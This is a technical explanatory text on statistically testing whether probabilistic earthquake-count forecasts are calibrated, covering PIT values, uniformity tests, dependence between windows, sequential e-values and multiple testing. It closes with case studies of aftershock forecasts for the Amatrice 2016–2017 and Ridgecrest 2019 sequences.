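Errors can even cancel out, leaving the histogram flat. Gneiting and colleagues demonstrate this with an example by Hamill. The outcome is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 around a mean that changes from window to window. In a random third of the windows the forecast is half a unit too high, in another third it is half a unit too low, and in the rest it has the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.3. Although every forecast is wrong, the histogram over 10,000 simulated windows was essentially flat, and the 90% intervals contained 89.5% of the outcomes.

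Gneiting and colleagues also include a forecaster who ignores all current information and always states the long-run distribution. This forecaster's histogram is flat too, but the 90% intervals are 4.65 units wide, compared with 3.29 for an ideal forecast. A flat histogram is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a good forecast. They recommend looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated.

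### Formal tests of uniformity

Histograms need a lot of data. With 100 independent windows and five bins, each bin holds 20 values on average if the forecast is correct, but anything from 12 to 28 is unremarkable. For short series, plotting the individual values in order works better.

In a quantile plot, the tester sorts the T randomised PIT values from smallest to largest and plots the k-th against its expected value, k/(T + 1). If the values are independent and uniform, the k-th smallest follows a beta distribution with parameters k and T + 1 − k, which gives a 95% range for each point. In the example with eight windows, the sixth smallest value is 0.275, below its range of 0.35 to 0.91, and the seventh is 0.407, below its range of 0.47 to 0.97. The points fall below the diagonal, as expected when forecasts are too high. Each range applies to one point at a time, so even when the forecasts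 are correct, the chance that at least one point falls outside its range is greater than 5%.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test reduces the plot to one statistic, D, the largest gap between u and the share of values at or below u. For eight independent uniform values, D exceeds 0.454 only 5% of the time. The randomised values in the example give 0.475, so the test narrowly rejects the forecasts. But the result depends on the random numbers drawn. If they had been 0.83, 0.77, 0.64, 0.90, 0.35, 0.58, 0.41 and 0.22, D would have been 0.41 and the test would not have rejected the same eight forecasts.

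Skipping the randomisation is worse. The raw δ2 values in the example give a D of only 0.27, because the high values from the quiet windows hide the overprediction. In a series of only quiet days, the test instead rejects a correct forecast. With 0.1 expected events a day, every δ2 is at least 0.905, so after two days D exceeds the limit of 0.842 for two values.

Funk and colleagues issued weekly forecasts of Ebola cases in the Western Area of Sierra Leone and later checked their calibration with the Anderson–Darling test, which is related to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test but gives more weight to the ends of the scale. To deal with the randomness, they drew ten sets of random numbers and averaged the p-values, which hardly varied between sets. They took an average of 0.01 or less as good evidence of miscalibration and one between 0.01 and 0.1 as some evidence. By this standard, the forecasts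 could be well calibrated one or two weeks ahead but became increasingly unreliable at longer horizons.

Wei and Held devised calibration tests for counts that need neither PIT values nor random numbers. They start from a score, a penalty that depends on the forecast and the observed count. The forecast itself implies an average and a variance for the penalty, so the tester can check whether the actual penalties were unusually large or small. One suitable score is that of Dawid and Sebastiani, (n − μ)²/σ² + 2 log σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the forecast. Subtracting its expected value leaves (n − μ)²/σ² − 1. For Poisson forecasts, the variance of this quantity is 2 + 1/λ, and the test statistic over T windows is

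z = (1/√T) × Σ [(n − λ)²/λ − 1] / √(2 + 1/λ).

If the forecasts are right and the windows are independent, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution. This version standardises each window separately, and the documentation of the R package surveillance, *Calibration Tests for Poisson or Negative Binomial Predictions*, recommends it for low counts. Meyer (2015) also provides an alternative in *R/calibration.R* that adds up the deviations first and then divides by their combined standard deviation.

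The test squares the deviation, so it does not distinguish forecasts that are too high from those that are too low. An example in the package's checks, R Project's *Calibration tests for Poisson or NegBin predictions* (2024), has six Poisson forecasts and a z of 6.1. Nearly all of that z value comes from two windows, one with 14 events and a forecast of 6, and the other with 63 events and a forecast of 100.

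The test can also miss overprediction. For the eight windows in the example, z is −0.54 and the p-value is 0.59. No count was far from its forecast, so the penalties were, if anything, a little smaller than expected. The evidence of overprediction is in the direction of the errors, which the average midpoint measures. Under a correct forecast, a midpoint has a variance of (1 − Σ P(n)³)/12, which is slightly less than the 1/12 of a uniform value unless counts are very small. For these eight forecasts, the average midpoint then has a standard deviation of 0.095. The observed average of 0.27 is 2.4 standard deviations below 0.5, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.015.

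All these p-values assume independent windows. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) advises against formal uniformity tests in most applied work, because forecast errors are often correlated and because the tests penalise even slight departures from perfect calibration. This sensitivity matters mainly for long series, where a test can reject a forecast for an error too small to affect any decision. With only eight windows, a test can instead miss an error large enough to matter, and dependence between the windows is a more serious concern than excess sensitivity.

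## Judging a series of windows that all err in the same direction

Suppose a forecaster issues ten forecasts, each a Poisson distribution with a mean of 12, and nine events occur in every window. Each forecast passes the number test, with a δ2 of 0.24. But the ten means add up to 120, and only 90 events occurred. If the windows are independent, the forecast for the total is a Poisson distribution with a mean of 120, which gives a probability of 0.003 for 90 or fewer events. A number test on the total therefore rejects the forecasts as too high.

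Adding up the counts from all the windows makes the test much more powerful. If the true mean is 9, testing a single window detects the error only 12% of the time. With ten windows, the tester rejects the forecasts as too high when the total is 98 or less, which happens 82% of the time. The expected shortfall grows in proportion to the number of windows, from 3 events to 30, while the standard deviation of the forecast total grows only with the square root of that number, from 3.5 to 11.

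All this assumes that a low count in one window doesn't make a low count in the next more likely. If it does, the same ten counts can be much weaker evidence.

### How dependence changes the verdict

Now suppose each forecast is a negative binomial distribution with mean 12 and variance 36, so that δ2 for nine events is 0.38. As before, we can think of this as a Poisson count with an uncertain rate. The rate could vary in two ways. Each window could have its own rate, unrelated to the others. Or a single uncertain multiplier, such as how productive an aftershock sequence is, could raise or lower the rate in all ten windows together. The forecast for any one window is the same in both cases, so tests of single windows can't tell them apart. The total can have very different distributions:

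| Forecast for each window | Relation between windows | Variance of the total | δ2 for a total of 90 | Highest total rejected as too low for the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | Independent | 120 | 0.003 | 98 |
| Negative binomial | Independent | 360 | 0.05 | 84 |
| Negative binomial | One shared multiplier | 2,520 | 0.31 | 41 |

With a shared multiplier, 24 of the 36 units of variance are common to all the windows, so any two counts have a correlation of 2/3. The formula for adding up regions, 1 + (S − 1)ρ, also applies to windows. With ten windows, the variance of the total is seven times as large as under independence, so they are equivalent to about 1.4 independent windows for judging the total. Even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5, because more windows average out the Poisson scatter but not the multiplier.

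Real records rarely show clearly how strong the dependence is. In the Italian catalogue that Werner and colleagues used, the variance of ten-year counts was more than double that of five-year counts. The excess over double implies a correlation of about 0.36 between neighbouring five-year counts, but with only ten pairs, this estimate is compatible with no correlation.

### Runs of low counts

A tester can also look only at the direction of the errors. If each count is equally likely to fall in the lower or upper half of its predictive distribution, and the windows are independent, the probability of ten low counts in a row is 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The probability is 0.011 for nine or more low counts out of ten and 0.055 for eight or more.

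A run like this can be unremarkable if the windows share a rate multiplier. When the multiplier accounts for nearly all the variation, the counts are either all low or all high, and the probability of ten low counts approaches one half. In the negative binomial example, Poisson scatter lowers that probability. The median count is 11, and the probability that all ten counts are below 11 is 0.12 with a shared multiplier, compared with 0.0004 with independent rates.

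A window can be treated as a fair coin flip only if the forecast distribution is split at its median, because counts fall below the mean of a right-skewed forecast more than half the time. For example, ten independent counts from a geometric distribution with mean 12 all fall below the mean with probability 0.008, about eight times the probability that a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row.

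With small counts, there may be no point that divides the distribution evenly. If a forecaster expects 0.1 events, zero has a probability of 90%, so a long series of zeros doesn't show overprediction. The tester can deal with this by choosing a cut-off for each window in advance and using the exact probability p that the count is at or below it. The distribution of the number of low counts then follows by adding one window at a time:

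P(k low counts after t windows) = pₜ × P(k − 1 after t − 1) + (1 − pₜ) × P(k after t − 1)

This procedure is called convolution. Alim used it to find the distribution of the number of busy cell-weeks. It allows each window to have a different probability but still assumes the windows are independent.

The sign test is less powerful than the test of the total. With a Poisson forecast of 12 and a true mean of 9, a sign test that rejects when at least nine of ten counts are below 12 detects the error about 38% of the time, while the test of the total detects it 82% of the time. The sign test is also easy to misuse. A tester who searches a year of 52 independent weekly windows for a run of ten low counts has about a 2% chance of finding one, compared with 0.1% for ten windows chosen in advance.

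### Forecasts reissued after every window

Whether the tester may treat the windows as independent depends largely on when the forecaster issued the forecasts. Many forecasters issue a new forecast after each window, using everything that has happened so far. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1997) proved in *Evaluating Density Forecasts* that the PIT values of such forecasts are independent if the model is correct, even when the outcomes are not.

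The proof that correct forecasts give independent PIT values starts by writing the joint probability of a series as a product of conditional probabilities: that of the first outcome, that of the second given the first, and so on. If each forecast is the correct conditional distribution, its PIT value is uniform whatever happened earlier. Knowing the earlier PIT values therefore doesn't change the distribution of the next one, so the values are independent. The proof is for continuous outcomes, but it also holds for counts with randomised PIT values if the tester draws a new random number for each window.

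A correct forecaster who assumes a shared multiplier and updates after each window learns from low counts, so the forecasts don't stay too high. Suppose the first forecast has a mean of 12 and every window has a count of nine. The gamma distribution for the rate shifts downward after each count, and the forecast mean falls to 10 for the second window, 9.6 for the third and 9.2 for the tenth.

If the forecaster instead reissues a forecast of 12 every time, they are claiming that the earlier low counts contain no information about the next one. The tester can therefore judge the total over the ten windows as if the windows were independent, without allowing for a shared multiplier.

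Dependence between the PIT values of reissued forecasts is evidence against the model, even if their histogram is flat. Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 values of a series whose variance rises and falls, as in financial markets, and forecast the second half using the long-run distribution of the first. The PIT histogram was almost perfectly flat, but the squared deviations of the PIT values from their average were strongly correlated over time, which showed that the forecasts did not account for the changes in variance.

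*Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) therefore tests for both properties, together called "complete calibration". It checks independence with the Ljung–Box test, which combines the correlations between PIT values one to four windows apart. This can't replace a test for bias, because forecasts that are too high by a constant proportion can have PIT values that are all low but vary independently around their average.

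The independence result holds only if the forecaster knew the full outcome of each window before forecasting the next. If last week's catalogue was still incomplete, one surprise can cause errors in two forecasts. Ten weeks in one aftershock sequence provide ten tests of the forecasts for that sequence. They can show that those forecasts were too high, but showing that the model overpredicts aftershocks in general takes several sequences.

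### One forecast for many windows

Suppose instead that the forecaster simulates all ten weeks at the start and never updates the forecast. The PIT values can then be dependent even if the model is perfect, because a simulated sequence that starts out productive will usually stay productive, and the real one may too.

The tester can take this dependence from the simulations. Each simulated catalogue covers all ten weeks, so it has its own total and number of low weeks. The δ2 for the total is the share of simulated catalogues with a total no larger than the observed one. To judge a run of low weeks, the tester finds the share of simulated catalogues with at least as many low weeks as the real record. Neither calculation assumes that the weeks are independent. If the model includes a shared multiplier, some simulated catalogues will be low in all ten weeks.

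To judge the weeks together, the tester needs the complete catalogues. If the forecaster saved only a separate distribution for each week, the tester can't recover how the weekly counts vary together.

### Why independent draws give the wrong total

With reissued forecasts, a tester might try to build a distribution for the total by drawing one simulated catalogue from each week's forecast, adding up their counts and repeating this many times. Savran and colleagues used a similar method to combine the magnitude distributions of their weekly forecasts, and called the result an approximation. They explain that independent Poisson forecasts are easy to add because the sum is also Poisson, but that catalogues simulated for later weeks are generally inconsistent with those for earlier weeks.

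The forecast for the second week starts from the earthquakes that actually occurred in the first. A simulated catalogue drawn from that forecast is therefore a continuation of the real first week, not of a simulated one. If a simulated first week contains a large earthquake, the model would predict many more aftershocks in the second week, but the drawn catalogue doesn't include them.

The difference can be large for the forecaster who updates a shared multiplier. At the start, the model's distribution for the ten-window total has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 50. If nine events then occur in every window, the means of the reissued forecasts add up to only 96, and the sum of independent draws from those forecasts has a standard deviation of 12. The distribution of that sum does not match any single prediction the model made, including its initial one. To get the exact distribution,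 the tester would have to simulate the whole experiment, reissuing the forecasts along every simulated history.

There is a simpler approximation. *Forecasting Point and Continuous Processes* describes the difference between the running count and its running forecast total as a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value is always its present value. In *Forecasting Point and Continuous Processes*, this means that the difference at any time is a fair price for its uncertain later value. For correct reissued forecasts, each window's error nₜ − μₜ therefore averages zero given the past, and the errors are uncorrelated. The tester can calculate

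Z = Σ (nₜ − μₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²),

where μₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the forecast for window t. With many windows of similar size, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution. For ten reissued negative binomial forecasts and a total of 90, Z is −30/√360, or −1.58, and the lower-tail probability is 0.057, close to the exact 0.052. The approximation is poor when the forecasts are very skewed or when one window contributes most of the variance.

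### When one window dominates the total

A run of overpredictions may not show up in the total if one window is much larger than the rest. Suppose a forecaster predicts 900 aftershocks in the first week and 12 in each of the next nine weeks, and 900 occur in the first week and 9 in each of the others. With independent Poisson forecasts, the observed total of 981 against a predicted 1,008 gives a δ2 of 0.20. For the last nine weeks alone, 81 observed against 108 predicted gives a δ2 of 0.004. Before seeing the results, the tester should decide whether to report the first week separately, because leaving it out afterwards would be cheating.

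Diebold and colleagues also suggest a running sum of PIT values, which gives every window the same weight. If the values are independent and uniform, the sum over m windows has mean m/2 and variance m/12, so it should lie within

m/2 ± 1.96 √(m/12)

about 95% of the time. For ten windows, this is 3.2 to 6.8. For counts, the tester can add up the midpoints instead. In the example with one large week, they come to about 2.3, well below the range.

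The two statistics measure different things. Someone planning for the total number of aftershocks will care most about the first week. A modeller who wants to know whether the forecasts are consistently too high will learn more from the PIT values.

### Overlapping windows

Some forecasters issue a new forecast before the previous window has ended. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) evaluated seven-day forecasts for Italy issued daily between 2005 and 2020. This gave 5,514 pairs of forecasts and counts, but each earthquake appeared in seven of them, except near the start and end of the record.

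Even if the daily counts were independent, neighbouring seven-day counts would have a correlation of 6/7, falling by 1/7 with each further day of separation. These correlations make the variance of an average over many windows seven times as large as it would be without overlap. The 5,514 forecasts therefore give about as much information about the average error as 788 separate weeks would, and clustering would reduce that equivalent number further.

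Diebold and colleagues propose splitting such a series into groups. For forecasts made h steps ahead, the tester puts every h-th PIT value into the same group, tests each group at a level of α/h and rejects the forecasts if any group fails. With seven-day forecasts made daily, one group contains the windows that start on Mondays, another those that start on Tuesdays, and so on. Each group is then tested at a level of 0.05/7, or about 0.007. This limits the overall chance of a false rejection to 5% but reduces power, which is a problem mainly when the record is short. A simpler choice is to pick one starting day in advance and test only that group.

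Forecasts made several steps ahead can have the same problem even when their windows don't overlap. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) notes that the PIT values of neighbouring forecasts can then be dependent, and restricts its own tests to one step ahead. *Evaluating the Calibration of Multi-Step-Ahead Density Forecasts Using Raw Moments* (2011) deals specifically with forecasts made several steps ahead.

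### Looking at the results as they arrive

Most testers look at the results before all ten windows are complete. If they test the running total at the 5% level after every window and stop at the first rejection, the probability of a false rejection rises to about 19% after ten windows and 25% after twenty, assuming the totals are roughly normal. A chapter of *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2024) begins with this "problematic practice of peeking at p-values".

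Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, solve the problem with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the forecasts are correct. It works like the payoff from a bet against the forecaster. The tester starts with one unit of money and bets all of it on each new PIT value, so the running total is the product of the e-values. If the forecasts are correct, the tester can't expect to make money, and the probability that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The tester can therefore check the total after every window and reject the forecasts at the 5% level as soon as it reaches 20.

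The bet has to be final before the next count is known. Arnold and colleagues fit a beta distribution to the earlier PIT values and use its density at the new value as the payoff. If earlier values were mostly low, the payoff is large when the next one is low too. They set the first ten payoffs to 1 because the fit would be unstable, so this method couldn't produce any evidence in the example with ten windows.

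For a short series, the tester can fix the bet in advance. To look for Poisson forecasts that are a third too high, they can divide the probability of the count under a mean of 9 by its probability under the forecast of 12. For n events, the payoff is

E = 0.75ⁿ × exp(3).

A count of nine contributes a factor of 1.51. The product is 17.7 after seven windows and 26.8 after eight, so the tester could reject the forecasts after the eighth. After ten windows it is 61. The reciprocal of an e-value is a conservative p-value, here 0.016. The test of the total gave a p-value of 0.003, but that is valid only if the tester had planned to stop at ten windows.

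With simulated catalogues, the payoff for a window with n observed events can be cⁿ divided by the average of c raised to the simulated counts, for any fixed c between 0 and 1. The payoff is larger when the count is lower, and its average under the forecast is 1, apart from simulation error. With the negative binomial forecasts and c = 0.9, the product of the payoffs over ten windows with nine events each is only 4.3. This is weak evidence, as was the δ2 of 0.05 for the total count.

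In simulations with 360 forecasts, Arnold and colleagues found that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was better at detecting biased forecasts, while their e-values were better at detecting the wrong spread. A tester who can commit to a fixed number of windows therefore has little reason to use e-values for overprediction alone. They are mainly useful for showing when the evidence appeared. For wind-gust forecasts at Schwerin in Germany, the e-value had exceeded ten million at the end of 2011, but the final e-value was close to zero and the PIT histogram over the full period looked nearly uniform. The forecasts had been biased in one direction until the end of 2011 and in the other afterwards.

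*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) reports similar episodes in monthly inflation forecasts. Some models were badly overconfident during the global financial crisis or the rise in inflation after the pandemic, and tests over the full sample often missed these failures.

Overlapping forecasts need a stricter rule. The tester again splits the series into h groups and multiplies the payoffs within each, then averages the highest product each group has reached so far. For a 5% test, this average must reach 20 × e × log(h), where e is about 2.718. With seven groups, the threshold is 106 instead of 20.

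### Testing many forecasts

Testing many models also raises the chance of a false rejection. If 25 correct models each face an independent 5% test, the probability that at least one fails is 72%. Models tested on the same earthquakes tend to fail together, so the real probability is usually lower, but it is hard to calculate.

The Bonferroni correction is valid however the tests depend on one another. The tester divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 25 models a level of 0.05 becomes 0.002 for each model, or 0.001 in each tail. The forecast of 120 events against 90 observed would then pass, because its δ2 of 0.003 is above 0.001. With e-values, the tester would reject a model only if its e-value reached 25/0.05, or 500. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) points out that e-values can also be used when hypotheses arrive one after another, as when modellers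 keep submitting new models to a running experiment.

To test whether one model is correct in all of several regions, the tester can average its e-values across the regions. The average is a valid e-value even if the regions are dependent. Multiplying the e-values requires a further condition, such as independence.

Trying several statistics on the same series is also multiple testing. A tester who calculates the total, the number of low counts and the sum of PIT values, then reports the smallest p-value, has run three tests.

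### A decision procedure

1. Before the first window, choose the main statistic, the significance level, the number of windows and whether to test for errors in both directions. The total suits a question about how many events to expect, and the sum of PIT values suits a question about consistent bias. List every other model and region that will face the same test, and apply a correction.

2. Establish when the forecaster issued each forecast and what data they had. If they reissued it after every window with complete data, treat the PIT values as independent under the model. If they issued one forecast for the whole series, compare the total or the run with the same quantity in each simulated catalogue.

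3. If the windows overlap, or forecasts went out before earlier outcomes were known, split the series into groups or use only one group chosen in advance.

4. Run the test at the planned end. If you want to look earlier, use e-values from the start, because switching to them after seeing an interesting p-value doesn't repair the error rate.

5. If the test rejects the forecasts, check whether one window is responsible. A single bad week is a different problem from ten forecasts that are each somewhat too high.

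6. If the test doesn't reject them, calculate its power against an error large enough to matter, such as forecasts a third too high. Low power means that the series is too short to settle the question.

7. If a single forecast covered all the windows and its complete catalogues no longer exist, calculate the result under independence and under a plausible shared multiplier. Call the overprediction systematic only if both calculations reject the forecasts. For the ten Poisson forecasts of 12, even a shared multiplier with a standard deviation of 15% raises the δ2 of the total from 0.003 to about 0.08.

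## Two aftershock forecasts that were too high week after week

Two studies of aftershock sequences, one in Italy and one in California, found that weekly forecasts were too high almost every time. The Californian series is much stronger evidence of overprediction because the forecasters issued a new forecast every week for eleven weeks, while in Italy a single forecast covered all ten weeks.

### Amatrice, 2016–2017

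The Italian sequence began with a magnitude 6.0 earthquake near Amatrice on 24 August 2016. *Monitoring soil radon during the 2016–2017 central Italy sequence* lists the other large shocks: magnitude 5.9 on 26 October, magnitude 6.5 on 30 October, and four above magnitude 5 on 18 January 2017.

Zhong forecast the aftershocks with a Bayesian ETAS model that ignores location. In this model, the rate of earthquakes at time t is

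λ(t) = μ + Σ K exp(α(mₕ − M₀)) × ((t − tₕ)/c + 1)^(−p),

where the sum runs over all earlier earthquakes, with magnitudes mₕ and times tₕ, and M₀ is the smallest magnitude in the catalogue. The background rate is μ, while c and p control how fast aftershocks die out. K scales the number of aftershocks, and α controls how steeply that number rises with magnitude.

Zhong treated three earthquakes in the sequence as mainshocks and forecast the ten weeks after each. For each forecast, Zhong fitted the model only to the earthquakes before the mainshock, because a large earthquake with no aftershocks yet would have distorted the estimates. The simulations then started from a history that included the mainshock.

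The first attempt to estimate the parameters failed for all but μ, because the data before the first mainshock contained no large earthquake with its aftershocks. Two more years of earlier data improved the estimates of c and p, but K and α remained almost undetermined.

After the second mainshock, all ten weekly counts fell inside the 95% interval, but every δ2 was below 0.5. After the third, all ten counts were again inside, and the δ2 values were around 0.5. Zhong takes the coverage as a sign of good prediction in both cases, but it is a weak sign because ten weekly counts can easily all fall inside the intervals of forecasts that are moderately too high.

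Zhong also scored each week with the continuous ranked probability score. For an observed count n, this is

Σ [F(k) − I(n ≤ k)]², summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …,

where I(n ≤ k) is 1 if n is at most k and 0 otherwise. A low score means that the forecast put most of its probability close to the observed count, so a vague forecast scores badly even if it passes the number test. The scores were much better after the third mainshock.

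Part of that improvement may not reflect better forecasting, because the score is in units of events. A correct Poisson forecast of 400 scores about twice as high on average as a correct forecast of 100. Zhong's text does not give the dates of the mainshocks. If the second and third were the two October earthquakes, the two forecasts covered nearly the same ten weeks and the comparison is fair. If the third was in January, the periods do not overlap and may have had very different counts. The δ2 values do not have this problem, so they are better evidence that the later forecast was less biased.

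### Why ten out of ten is weaker than it looks

The ten weekly forecasts use the same fit and the same history, which ends at the mainshock. Zhong counted each week's events in the simulated catalogues and describes no update between weeks. The weekly forecasts are therefore parts of a single forecast, and one error in the mainshock's productivity can make all ten too high.

If the weeks were independent, the probability that all ten counts would fall below their forecast medians would be 1/1,024. But suppose the expected count falls from 400 in the first week to 15 in the tenth, and the forecaster knows the mainshock's productivity only to within about 40%. If Poisson scatter is the only other source of variation, all ten counts would fall below the medians of a correct forecast roughly one time in four.

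Judging the ten weeks together would require the complete simulated catalogues, but Zhong reports only weekly results. Without the catalogues, ten low results out of ten do not establish systematic overprediction here, because as evidence they are closer to one low result than to ten.

### The parameter that links magnitude to aftershocks

Zhong tentatively attributes the overprediction to α. The fits before the second and third mainshocks gave overlapping posterior distributions for the other four parameters, but widely separated ones for α. The estimated magnitude distributions were also similar, so a difference in the simulated magnitudes is an unlikely cause.

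One earlier mainshock provides little information about α, because a high α with a low K can produce as many aftershocks as a low α with a high K. Zhong found in artificial catalogues that fixing either parameter too high lowered the estimate of the other. This trade-off has little effect on the forecast if the next mainshock is the same size, but it matters if the next one is larger. Suppose the fit reproduces the number of direct aftershocks of a magnitude 6.0 earthquake exactly, but with an α of 2.5 when the true value is 2. For a magnitude 6.5 earthquake, the forecast number of direct aftershocks is then too high by a factor of exp(0.5 × 0.5), or 1.28.

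This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fully fit the results. If the data had contained too little information, the first posterior for α should have been wide and overlapped the second. The lack of overlap suggests that the first posterior was too narrow, or that productivity really differed between the mainshocks, which a single α cannot represent. With only two fits to compare, Zhong calls for more experiments.

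Serafini, Lindgren and Naylor (2022), in *Approximation of Bayesian Hawkes Process with Inlabru*, applied the same method to the same sequence but reissued the forecast every day for 120 days, and again after any earthquake above magnitude 5.5. Each forecast consisted of 10,000 simulated catalogues, each with parameters drawn separately from the posterior. Almost all the counts fell inside the 95% intervals, including every count above 50. But they had fitted the model to the whole sequence, including the earthquakes they then forecast, so the result can't show whether daily updating would have prevented Zhong's overprediction.

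### Ridgecrest, 2019

The Ridgecrest sequence in California included a magnitude 6.4 earthquake on 4 July 2019 and a magnitude 7.1 mainshock about a day and a half later. Savran and colleagues tested UCERF3-ETAS forecasts for the eleven weeks after the mainshock. UCERF3-ETAS combines ETAS with a model of California's known faults, and the US Geological Survey was considering it for official use. Each forecast consisted of 100,000 simulated catalogues. Milner, the model's primary developer, said in a talk that one forecast took about seven hours on 36 compute nodes.

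Each weekly forecast started from the earthquakes recorded up to that point. Savran and colleagues counted earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more within 143 kilometres of the mainshock, then repeated the number test with a threshold of 3.5. Catalogues miss many small earthquakes just after a large one, so the researchers raised the threshold for the first days in both the simulated and real catalogues. The forecasters calculated most of the forecasts while the sequence was under way, but calculated the first one later, in September, with the model's default settings.

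For the first week, the median forecast was 925 earthquakes, with a 95% range of 751 to 2,482, and 829 occurred. The range extends 174 below the median but more than 1,500 above it because a few simulated sequences included another very large earthquake with its own aftershocks. A count only 10% below the median therefore had a δ2 of 0.185.

The first three columns of the table come from the study, and the others follow from δ1 and δ2:

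| Week | δ1 | δ2 | Result at 0.025 per tail | Midpoint | Running e-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.185 | Pass | 0.184 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.326 | Pass | 0.319 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.006 | Reject: too high | 0.006 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0.958 | 0.052 | Pass | 0.047 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.002 | Reject: too high | 0.002 | 17 |
| 6 | 0.907 | 0.114 | Pass | 0.104 | 30 |
| 7 | 0.399 | 0.636 | Pass | 0.619 | 23 |
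| 8 | 0.998 | 0.004 | Reject: too high | 0.003 | 46 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.002 | Reject: too high | 0.002 | 92 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.008 | Reject: too high | 0.007 | 182 |
| 11 | 1.000 | 0.000 | Reject: too high | 0.000 | 365 |

Six of the eleven forecasts failed the number test individually. Because the forecasters reissued the forecast every week, the tester can treat the weeks as independent under the model. A correct model would then produce six or more rejections for overprediction in about one of every ten million such series of eleven forecasts.

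Apart from week 7, the observed counts were also low relative to the forecasts in the weeks that passed. The midpoints add up to 1.3, far below the range of 3.6 to 7.4 expected from eleven correct forecasts. Savran and colleagues applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the δ2 values. Nine of the eleven values are 0.185 or less, compared with about two expected under a uniform distribution, and the p-value is 0.00008. The test also rejected uniformity for earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 or more, but these are a subset of the same earthquakes, so the result is not independent confirmation. The study included several other tests and a second model, but a p-value this small would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for a hundred tests.

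The last column tracks the accumulated evidence against the model as the running product of 1 + δ1 − δ2. This product is a valid e-value because δ1 − δ2 averages zero under a correct forecast and is never below −1. It passes 20 after the sixth week, so a tester who had chosen this test in advance could have rejected the model at the 5% level then, with five weeks left.

### How large the errors were

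Savran and colleagues measured each forecast's error from its mode, the most probable count. By this measure the forecasts were too high in ten of eleven weeks, by about 50% on average and by 140% in the worst week. Five were within 20% of the observed count, so the other six must have been too high by at least about 75% on average. The mode is a lenient standard because it usually lies below the median in a distribution with a long upper tail. If the forecasts had been correct, we would expect more than half of the observed counts to be above it.

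An average over weeks gives a week with a few earthquakes the same weight as the first week, which had 829. The catalogue lists 1,362 earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more over the 77 days, most of them in that first week, when the median forecast was only 12% above the count. The forecasts were therefore probably much more accurate for the total than the 50% figure suggests.

### The explanation from Ridgecrest

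UCERF3-ETAS used aftershock parameters estimated from statewide California data. Savran and colleagues attribute the overprediction to Ridgecrest's differences from the state average. Milner and colleagues had found that the mainshock triggered many aftershocks directly, but that those aftershocks triggered relatively few of their own.

This could explain why the first two weeks were closer than most of the later ones. Early on, the extra direct aftershocks would partly make up for the missing secondary ones. Each later forecast started from a long list of recorded aftershocks and applied the average Californian triggering rate to every one of them. As secondary aftershocks made up more of the expected total, the forecasts would become too high. But this is an inference from the timing, and week 7 doesn't fit it.

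The geological faults in the model are unlikely to have caused the overprediction. Savran and colleagues also ran a version without faults, which behaves much like an ordinary ETAS model. Its median forecasts were identical to those of the version with faults from the second week on, and it failed the uniformity test with a p-value of 0.00003. They also cite *The predictive skills of elastic Coulomb rate-and-state aftershock forecasts* (2020), in which conventional ETAS models with statewide parameters overpredicted the same sequence.

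The weekly updates added new earthquakes to the history but did not change the parameters, so the same error could recur for eleven weeks.

### Whether the Ridgecrest forecasts were still useful

Savran and colleagues concluded that the forecasts were useful despite failing. The model roughly followed the decay of the sequence, even though it used generic parameters and ran in near real time. They describe their uniformity test as much stricter than a check of whether forecasts are approximately right. They add that usefulness depends on the purpose, and that emergency planners may care most about the probability of a rupture on a nearby fault.

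The first part of this argument is convincing. An emergency manager who expects 15 small earthquakes in a week and gets 10 is little worse off. But the number test can neither support nor undermine the claim about fault ruptures, since a forecast could have the right weekly counts and badly wrong probabilities for rare large earthquakes. Those probabilities were also unstable. According to Milner, in the week after the magnitude 7.1 mainshock, the forecast chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake on the nearby Garlock fault within a month rose from 0.6% to 1.7% and then to 4.3%, only because the forecasters changed how they drew the mainshock's rupture.

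### Comparing the two records

All ten of Zhong's forecasts passed, while six of the eleven at Ridgecrest failed, but this doesn't mean the Italian model was less biased. The UCERF3-ETAS simulations all used fixed parameters. If Zhong drew new parameters for each simulated catalogue, as Serafini and colleagues did, that alone would have made the Italian intervals wider. *Bayesian Estimation of the ETAS Model for Earthquake Occurrences* (2021) compares the two approaches for a large earthquake in southern California that was followed by 338 more. A forecast with fixed best-fit parameters was too narrow to be consistent with that count, but a Bayesian forecast from the same type of model was consistent with it.

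The direction of the error depended on the model as well as on the earthquakes, so these were not simply unusually quiet sequences that any forecaster would have overpredicted. Italy's official forecasts, which combine several clustering models and cover earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, underestimated the number of earthquakes in the Amatrice sequence, according to *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*. At Ridgecrest, an older model that assumes a smooth decay after the mainshock alternated between forecasts that were too low and too high. *Aftershock Forecasts Following the M6.4 and M7.1 Ridgecrest, California Earthquakes* adds that the model's estimated decay rate had not settled after four months.

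The Ridgecrest record shows that UCERF3-ETAS, as its modellers specified it, was wrong about that sequence. Two different faults could produce this record. The model might forecast too many aftershocks everywhere in California, or it might be right on average but wrongly treat every sequence as average. In the second case, its forecasts would be too high for weeks in one sequence and too low for weeks in another. More weeks of data from Ridgecrest could not show which fault the model has.

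Other sequences could show whether the model is biased. If its forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low for each sequence, the probability of it being too high for all six would be 1/64, or about 0.016. This slightly overstates the evidence for bias, because a few very productive sequences can raise the average above the count in most sequences.

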